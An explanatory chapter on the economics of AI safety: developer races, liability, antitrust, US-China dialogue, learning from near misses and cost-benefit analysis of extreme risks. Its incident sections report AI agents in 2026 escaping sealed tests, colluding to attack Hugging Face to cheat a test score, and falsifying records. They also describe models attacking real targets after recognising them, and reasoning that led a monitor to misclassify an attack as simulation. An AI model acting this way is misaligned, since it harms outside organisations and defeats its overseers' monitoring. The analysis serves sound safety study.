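Liability and insurance give a developer reasons to be careful, but competition pushes it to hurry, because a rival can take its customers while it works on safety. Governments face a similar problem when deciding how strictly to regulate, since strict rules may send business abroad.

### What customers will pay for

Businesses will pay more for an AI bookkeeper that makes fewer errors, but the tail company's $100 million safeguard is much harder to sell. It saves an average of $500 million a year, or about six cents for each of the world's eight billion people. If the company has a million customers and passes on the cost, each pays $100 a year for six cents' worth of protection. Even a customer who cares about strangers cannot tell from the company's record whether the safeguard works, and buying from a safer company does not protect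 anyone from its rivals' systems.

According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This is a good argument about a model that deletes its owner's files, but a poor one about a model that would help a terrorist build a weapon, because that model may serve every other customer perfectly well.

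### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for $100 billion of profit, and each can be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, they split the profit equally. If only one is fast, it gets $90 billion and the careful one gets $10 billion. Each fast developer adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost outsiders $1 trillion, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion of that. Going fast therefore earns a developer an extra $40 billion and costs it an average of $1 billion in damages, while the average cost to society is $10 billion.

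| Profit after expected damages | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A $50 billion, B $50 billion | A $10 billion, B $89 billion |
| A is fast | A $89 billion, B $10 billion | A $49 billion, B $49 billion |

A earns $39 billion more by being fast than by being careful, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go fast and earn slightly less than if both had been careful, which makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Outsiders face an expected loss of $20 billion, of which the developers would pay $2 billion.

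Making each developer fully liable would not end this race. A developer's expected damages would rise to $10 billion, still far less than the $40 billion it gains from speed. That gain comes out of the rival's profit, so it does not make the world any richer. Under full liability, a developer would stay careful only if speed would win it less than 60% of the profit. With damages capped at $100 billion, that threshold is 51%.

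The example leaves out that speed can also benefit customers. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If two fast developers brought forward cures and other benefits worth more than $20 billion to the public, racing would be better for the world on average, despite the risk. But the developers would race even if the public gained nothing.

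Real developers compete repeatedly, so they can retaliate against cheating. Suppose the two agree to be careful, the same $100 billion is at stake every year, and both go fast permanently after any breach. A developer that cheats gains $39 billion in the first year and loses $1 billion in every later year. Cheating is more profitable unless the developer discounts future profits by less than about 2.6% a year, and few companies use a rate that low.

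If the other developer could discover the breach and respond within a month, the cheating developer would gain only about $3 billion. The agreement would then hold at discount rates of up to about 35% a year. This assumes that a month's lead disappears once the other developer speeds up. If the lead were permanent, retaliation would come too late.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

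A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is *enmity*. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

If there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), capped at 1. If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again capped at 1. When e is 1, a winning team with a lead of 0.6 accepts a 40% chance of disaster, while one with a lead of 1 or more takes every precaution.

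The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1 and µ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, cuts corners to win. More teams usually increase the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Halving it in the five-team race lowers the chance of disaster to 20% if no team knows any capabilities, and to about 45% if every team knows all of them.

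These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single race in which extra safety always slows a team down and no government can step in. The model probably understates the danger in one respect, because its teams bear the full harm of a disaster, while most of the damage from a real developer's disaster could fall on outsiders. It may overstate the danger in another, because real developers can earn billions without finishing first and so have less reason to treat a rival's success as a disaster.

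### What can weaken the race

Developers would have more reason to restrain one another if an accident at one company ruined the whole industry's reputation. Suppose a catastrophe wiped out both developers' profits in the two-developer game. Agreeing to be careful would then be worth about $2 billion to each instead of $1 billion. But a developer that broke the agreement would still gain $38 billion, and a careful one could lose its reputation through its rival's mistake. Shared damage therefore gives developers a reason to monitor competitors but only a weak reason to slow down alone.

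Customers who pay for security could do more to slow developers down. If enough of them chose the careful developer over the fast one, the fast one's share of the profit would stay below 51%, and neither would go fast. This is most likely where the same precaution protects both the customer's data and the public.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a similar effect in hiring. He asks people who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for a leading company, though he concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the field.

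In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to compete on capability as well as on safety. He argues that this is a bad trade-off if even the safest company's standards are too low. He also suspects that job candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired. Amodei's account is plausible for practices that recruits can see, but it comes from the head of the company that benefits from it.

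A leader may also be able to slow down and stay ahead, as in the race where every team knows the others' capabilities. Whether it slows down depends on how far ahead it thinks it is.

### Safety as a global public good

Economists call protection from a global catastrophe a *global public good* because every country benefits from it, including those that contribute nothing. A government that counts mainly its own losses will therefore leave much of the work to others.

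How hard it is for countries to cooperate depends on how their efforts combine. Economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) distinguishes public goods that depend on total effort from those that depend on the weakest participant. Every country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions helps to limit climate change, even if others do not. Eradicating smallpox, by contrast, required every country to succeed, because the disease could have spread again from any country where it survived.

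Suppose ten equal countries share an expected loss of $100 billion a year, and safeguards would cost each of them $2 billion a year.

| | Total effort | Weakest participant |
|---|---|---|
| What one country's safeguards save the world | $10 billion | $100 billion if the other nine have acted, otherwise nothing |
| That country's share of the saving | $1 billion | $10 billion or nothing |
| Whether it pays the $2 billion | No | Yes, if it trusts the other nine |

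Everyday AI-assisted cybercrime is closer to the total-effort case, because each developer that blocks criminals prevents some attacks. Biological weapons are closer to the weakest-participant case, because a terrorist needs only one capable model without safeguards and can look for it anywhere. Loss of control has features of both, because each careless developer adds to the risk, as in the two-developer game, but a single uncontrolled system could harm every country. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports Amodei's argument that voluntary measures are not enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

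In the weakest-participant case, the last country has a strong reason to join, but it could also profit from staying out, so the case may be harder to solve than it looks. If strict rules elsewhere drove more than $8 billion of business a year to that country, it would do better to refuse. Developers cannot relocate quickly because they need scarce chips and huge data centres to train frontier models, but their customers can buy from another country over the internet.

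Amodei would combine American safety rules with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres. The controls and limits would make it harder for the most dangerous work to move to China, and would also protect his own company from Chinese competitors.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei called for the kind of agreement that the two developers in the game cannot reach alone. He wrote that commercial incentives could make AI's risks worse and that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The Hugging Face attack had also alarmed him. He argued that even another year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make the models safer.

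He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer, with access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours.

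This fits the game, in which both developers would earn more if they could hold each other to an agreement. Anthropic's decision to commit on its own only to the evaluators fits it too. According to thezvi, Anthropic's S-1 makes clear that the company will adopt the rest of the plan only if the whole industry does. He also reads Anthropic as claiming in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of building better AI.

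The sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the S-1's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

The evaluators could make an agreement easier to keep, because in the repeated game they might cut the time to discover cheating from a year to a month. But Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators should report on each developer's precautions without revealing how close its rivals are. Evaluators also need real access and independence. OpenAI promised to admit them too, but thezvi says neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying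 one evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

### Companies that slowed down alone

The game predicts that neither developer will slow down by itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a training method that rewards a model for good results) and slowed other development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 30 November 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed its next model.

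Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January. It also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt from the wait.

These pauses are weaker evidence against the game than they appear. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, so OpenAI itself had more to lose by carrying on. Anthropic intended its delay partly to protect its next model from theft, which is in its owners' interest. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when the work is finished.

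Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to make the company fall behind its competitors. But index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the increase is hard to interpret.

Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Mythos from February to June is harder to reconcile with the two-developer game, in which a company would have released it. Amodei later said that the delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", though this is his own estimate. The delay does fit Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a developer that is far enough ahead can be careful.

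In November, Amodei asked for a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. The law would also let regulators block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. In the game, a law forcing both developers to be careful would leave each $1 billion better off. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to want a rule it would not follow alone, and the rule can still be good for the public.

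### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

Without such a law, developers would have to agree among themselves to slow down, which could be illegal. Holland & Knight explain that a court might view such an agreement as competitors restricting output or innovation, which would violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Amodei asked for a waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

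The government's response was mostly hostile. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law already allowed cooperation on safety and invited developers to bring him their concerns. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*).

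The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. That reasoning could cover warnings about dangerous AI behaviour, but it does not clearly cover an agreement on when to release models. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. This might reduce the risk from each model, but developers would still gain as much as before by moving fast.

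Critics have good reason to worry about collusion. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. If the two developers in the game used a safety agreement to raise prices and take another $18 billion from customers, the public would be no better off than under the race.

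Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily and then asks governments to require them of its competitors, which could raise those competitors' costs. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, but a start-up would have to comply as soon as it caught up with the leaders.

Antitrust experts disagree about whether an agreement between developers to slow down would be lawful. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks developers hurt their case by talking about a slowdown, because economists will ask whether the agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He says they could have presented slower releases as a consequence of joint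 safety testing. A law that set the same waiting period for everyone would avoid most of this dispute, since competitors would not need an agreement.

### The United States and China

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, both responses are signs of high enmity.

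Amodei also opposes stopping American development, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and thezvi thinks its lead is even larger. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, China has more reason to hurry and the United States has less room to slow down.

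The United States and China have nevertheless begun to talk about AI. Their teams discussed it during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Trump met President Xi Jinping later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China also confirmed plans for a round of talks in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

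It is unclear whether the November round took place. Russia's state news agency reported on 11 November that Bessent had described the dialogue as established (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. These measures could reduce misunderstandings but would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

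A warning channel could still help one country contain an attack that began in the other, if the government sending the warning knew about the attack. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

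## Learning from accidents and near misses

Most safety rules are responses to accidents. Lawmakers who cannot agree on a precaution may pass it within months of a disaster, once the public has seen the harm and knows its cause. Such rules have made medicines and air travel much safer, but only because society could recover from the accidents that prompted them.

### The law that followed thalidomide

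In 1957 the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney independently linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in West Germany that November, after it had harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide.

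Few of thalidomide's victims were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe. The scandal nevertheless revived a drug bill that had stalled in Congress, and the bill passed in 1962 without a vote against it. Until then, a company could sell a new drug if the agency did not object in time. The new law required companies to prove through controlled studies that a drug worked, wait for approval before selling it, and report side effects afterwards.

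Society can correct a harmful error only if it survives the error, notices it, and traces the harm to its cause soon enough to prevent more harm. Thalidomide met all these conditions. The deformities it caused were so unusual that a few cases in one hospital stood out, and doctors found the cause within about four years. If the drug had caused 10,000 extra heart attacks among elderly patients, it might have stayed on sale for decades.

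Any of these conditions could fail in an AI catastrophe. The tail company's first accident costs $1 trillion. If a model slightly weakened the security of a million customers' software, the change would be hard to notice. Investigators might never connect a pathogen with the model that helped design it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for an accident also makes a technology more expensive to correct. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

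Suppose removing a feature from an AI model costs $10 million before release, but $2 billion once a million businesses have built their work around it. If the feature is dangerous, it will cause $1 billion of damage. Before release, a regulator should remove it even if the chance of danger is only 5%, because the expected damage is $50 million. After release, removing it costs more than it saves, even if the regulator is certain of the danger.

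Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected cheaply. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

The dilemma is weaker when experts can foresee the harm. About ten years ago, OpenAI described a game-playing agent that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. This is *reward hacking*, where an AI system earns its reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies the same fault as a main cause of the July attack. Researchers already knew about the fault, but it did little damage until agents could break into other companies' computers.

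### How other industries use near misses

A *precursor* is an incident in which some, but not all, of the steps towards a catastrophe occurred. Precursors are more common than catastrophes, so an industry that studies them can learn sooner and with less harm.

The nuclear industry once overlooked a very clear warning from a near miss. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and shut off the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the fault in about twenty minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged his company to send its customers clearer instructions. The company still had not done so eighteen months later, when a similar valve failure and the same operator mistake led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

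In 1979 the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to look for near misses systematically. Analysts take a real incident, enter whatever failed into the plant's risk model, and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and allowed damage to the reactor core. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC estimated that this had raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000.

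These numbers are only as accurate as the risk models behind them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory applied the method to incidents from 1969 to 1979 and got results that implied roughly 2 to 5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, more than thirty times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate of 1 per 20,000 reactor-years. The worldwide record up to 2012 lies between the two, at roughly 2 to 3 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years.

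Aviation also collects reports of smaller mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after a misunderstanding about when it could descend, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The reports reveal hazards that would otherwise go unrecorded, but they cannot measure how common those hazards are, because nobody knows what fraction of incidents people report.

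### From near misses to a probability

Suppose three barriers stand between an AI agent and a catastrophe. Its training makes it refuse harmful actions, a sealed test environment keeps it off the internet, and staff can stop the test. The first two barriers fail together ten times a year, and staff fail to stop the agent in 1% of those cases. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

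A company can detect changes much sooner from near misses than from catastrophes. If a new model raises the number of near misses from ten a year to twenty, the increase is about three standard deviations, and the company should notice it within a year.

But ten near misses are weak evidence about the staff. If staff stop the agent all ten times, their true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, by the reasoning behind the 3/n bound. The company would need about 300 near misses, or thirty years' worth, to show from the record that the rate was no higher than 1%.

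Drills could test the staff more quickly, but whatever causes the training and the seal to fail may also make the staff's job harder. Staff who stop 99% of agents in drills may do worse when hundreds of agents cooperate over a weekend.

| Chance that staff fail once the other barriers have failed | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 89% |

### AI agents that escaped their tests in 2026

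OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, reconstructed the attack from over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of their work. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, looking for a way to cheat on the test. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, though such tasks made up only 22% of the test.

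OpenAI had several chances to intervene, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a shared message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July alert still did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
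| 5 July | An alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of a shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on the same service | OpenAI stopped the test and, the next day, linked it to Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI stopped the test almost a week too late. The attack had already wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR could not establish why so many ended then. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. By the time OpenAI intervened, agents had gained control of part of OpenAI's research network.

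By 25 July, OpenAI had shut down the model mainly responsible. Only a few employees used that model, so it was still at the stage in Collingridge's dilemma when a technology is easy to control. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

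Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In one incident, a model published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems before the host site's security tools removed it after about an hour. In another, the model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

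Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence. Anthropic added monitors that can block an escape attempt as it happens, and asked outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed from January to August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as severe.

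Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports a similar incident at AISI, which tests AI models for the British government. During a test in July, Anthropic's model tried to sabotage a real software project but failed. When AISI investigated, the model often continued even after AISI told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

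The Australian case involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and about three months passed before the prime minister announced it. Such delays matter because other organisations may have the same weakness.

### Precursors or ordinary security failures

There is a good case that these were ordinary security failures. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company already had such monitors for other work but did not run them on these tests.

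The models also lacked the safeguards included in the versions customers use. OpenAI found that its usual instructions and software controls could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the test. Its technical report calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required several unusual conditions at once.

But OpenAI also calls the attack a "warning shot". Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused. One agent hesitated until another posted a message telling it to go ahead. Better network security would have contained these agents but would not have made them less willing to attack.

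In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. By September, it had instead concluded that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed one incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

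Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors would have missed this incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the attack as only a simulation. One piece of bad reasoning can therefore defeat two barriers, which is the kind of dependence that raises the risk in the worked example. Another new monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

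An incident can be both an ordinary fault and a precursor of a worse accident. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was an ordinary fault, but it was also a precursor because so few safeguards remained. At OpenAI, the agents' training, the sealed environment and the response to early alerts all failed. The damage stayed small partly because the agents were pursuing a test score, which nobody had designed as a safeguard. It is therefore reasonable to treat the attack as a precursor of a larger cyberattack or of loss of control, though it is little help in judging the risk of biological weapons.

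Nobody can yet say how close the test agent's escape came to causing a catastrophe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can calculate this for a reactor incident because it has a model of the plant, but no comparable model exists for the steps between an agent's escape and a catastrophe. The agent was running without safeguards, which is only partly reassuring because developers deliberately test new and more capable models that way.

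### What near misses cannot reveal

Companies will not report every near miss. If the company in the worked example reports only two of its ten, an outside analyst will put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 2% instead of 10%. If the company then improves its monitoring and reports six, it will appear three times as dangerous as before.

A legal duty to report would not help with incidents that a company has failed to notice. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

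Investigators also depend on the companies for access. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledged that its work might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern influenced some of its editing, but it stood by its conclusions. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, does not need an airline's invitation.

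METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs produced the behaviour, and into whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, by which time the developer may have a new model. Even with full access to its own records, Anthropic could not find a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

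The records may become less reliable. METR found agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors use. If more capable agents could alter those logs, investigators might mistake a serious incident for a harmless one.

Near misses can also make people complacent. NASA's engineers found damaged seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets after several flights, but managers came to regard the damage as acceptable because each shuttle had returned safely. In 1986 a seal failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

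The managers' reasoning had some merit, because surviving a near miss is some evidence that the last barrier is strong. Suppose an analyst thinks staff fail to stop an agent either 1% or 20% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. After ten successful interventions, the probability of the 20% rate falls from 50% to about 11%. But this inference holds only if conditions stay the same. *Challenger* launched in unusually cold weather, which stiffened the seals, and a developer's next model may be harder to stop.

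Some catastrophes may have no milder version to learn from. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. The cult had used a harmless vaccine strain, nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not discover the attack until after the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. With better advice, a similar group might succeed at its first attempt with a contagious pathogen. An AI system that concealed a dangerous goal until nobody could stop it would likewise have caused no recorded incidents before then.

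## Cost-benefit analysis when losses are extreme

A regulator who cannot wait for the first accident has to decide in advance whether a safeguard is worth its cost. The usual method is *cost-benefit analysis*, which compares the cost of a rule with the harm it would prevent. Moderate errors in the figures seldom change the result for routine risks, but when losses are extreme, the result can depend on how the analyst values deaths and how much of the tail of the loss distribution the analysis includes.

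### The value of a life and a $5 billion rule

The benefit of a safety rule is the reduction in expected loss. To include deaths in that sum, regulators use the *value of a statistical life*, which they work out from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies routinely use $10 million or more, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

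Suppose a rule would cost $5 billion a year and halve a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of an AI catastrophe. Whether the rule passes a cost-benefit test depends on how much the catastrophe would destroy.

| | $1 trillion of property and income | 100 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the loss | $1 trillion | $1,000 trillion |
| Expected yearly benefit of the rule | $0.5 billion | $500 billion |
| Smallest cut in yearly risk that would justify $5 billion | 5 in 1,000 | 5 in a million |
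| Verdict | Fails | Passes |

The rule would fail a cost-benefit test that counted only the financial loss, even if it removed the risk completely, because the risk is only 1 in 1,000 to begin with. It would pass once the deaths were counted, even at a hundredth of the effectiveness its supporters claimed.

Nobody would have to pay the $1,000 trillion, which is more than the world has. The rule lowers the average person's yearly risk of death by about 6 in a million. At the American value of a life, that reduction is worth about $60 a person, and the rule costs about 60 cents a person. Most countries are poorer and would use a lower value, but the rule saves an average of 50,000 lives a year, so it passes at any value above $100,000 a life.

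Opponents of the rule would therefore do better to dispute the risk estimates than the value placed on a life. They could argue that AI is very unlikely to kill 100 million people, or that the rule would not halve the risk.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

Cost-benefit analysis can justify almost any rule if the stakes are high enough. At $10 million each, the lives of all eight billion people are worth $80,000 trillion, so a $5 billion rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk of extinction by 1 in 16 million. No regulator could distinguish an effect that small from no effect, so anyone who wanted a rule adopted could claim it. Counting future generations would make the necessary effect even smaller.

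One response is to ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in a million. But a regulator who applied that limit to each activity separately would ignore a thousand activities that each fell just below it, even though together they would carry a risk of about one in a thousand.

A better check is to add up the claimed risk reductions. If the total yearly risk of 100 million deaths is 1 in 1,000, eliminating it would be worth $1 trillion a year, so all the rules together cannot be worth more than that. If the supporters of fifty rules each claim that their rule removes a tenth of the risk, they cannot all be right. A regulator can also require evidence for the parts of a claim that can be tested, such as how often a safeguard stops an attacker. Neither check establishes the total risk, and estimates of it are unreliable.

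### Weitzman's dismal theorem

So far the calculation has treated every dollar as equally valuable, but losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. Economists often represent this with a utility function of the form

U(c) = c^(1 − η) ÷ (1 − η)

where c is consumption and η measures *relative risk aversion*. The value of one more dollar, or *marginal utility*, is then c^(−η). If η is 2, halving a society's consumption makes each extra dollar four times as valuable to it.

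This makes little difference when losses are moderate but a very large difference when they are extreme. Suppose η is 2 and a society faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collapse in consumption.

| Consumption left after the collapse | Expected loss | Most the society would pay to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09% of consumption | 0.9% of consumption |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

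The 99% and 99.9% collapses have almost the same expected loss, yet the society would pay more than five times as much to avoid the 99.9% collapse. An analyst who considers collapses only up to 99% will therefore give very different advice from one who includes the 99.9% case.

Martin Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that, under some conditions, there is no point beyond which a cost-benefit analysis can safely ignore more extreme and less likely losses. Drawing on 22 climate studies, he guessed that there was a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, but he stressed that these numbers were very crude.

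His argument starts from the logarithm of future consumption, y = ln C, with present consumption set to 1. Marginal utility is then e^(−ηy), and its expected value is

E[C^(−η)] = ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

where f(y) is the probability density of y. Apart from a discount for time, this is how much present consumption people would give up for one more certain unit in the future.

If y follows a normal distribution with known mean μ and standard deviation s, the integral equals exp(−ημ + ½η²s²), which is finite. But nobody knows s for an unprecedented disaster. An analyst who starts with no strong view about s and estimates it from limited observations should predict y with a Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution in the middle but has far heavier tails. These tails shrink only as a power of y, while marginal utility grows exponentially.

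Suppose the density in the tail is proportional to |y|^(−10) and η is again 2.

| Consumption falls from | Density falls by a factor of | Marginal utility rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 to 1/100 | 1,024 | 100 |
| 1/100 to 1/1,000 | 58 | 100 |
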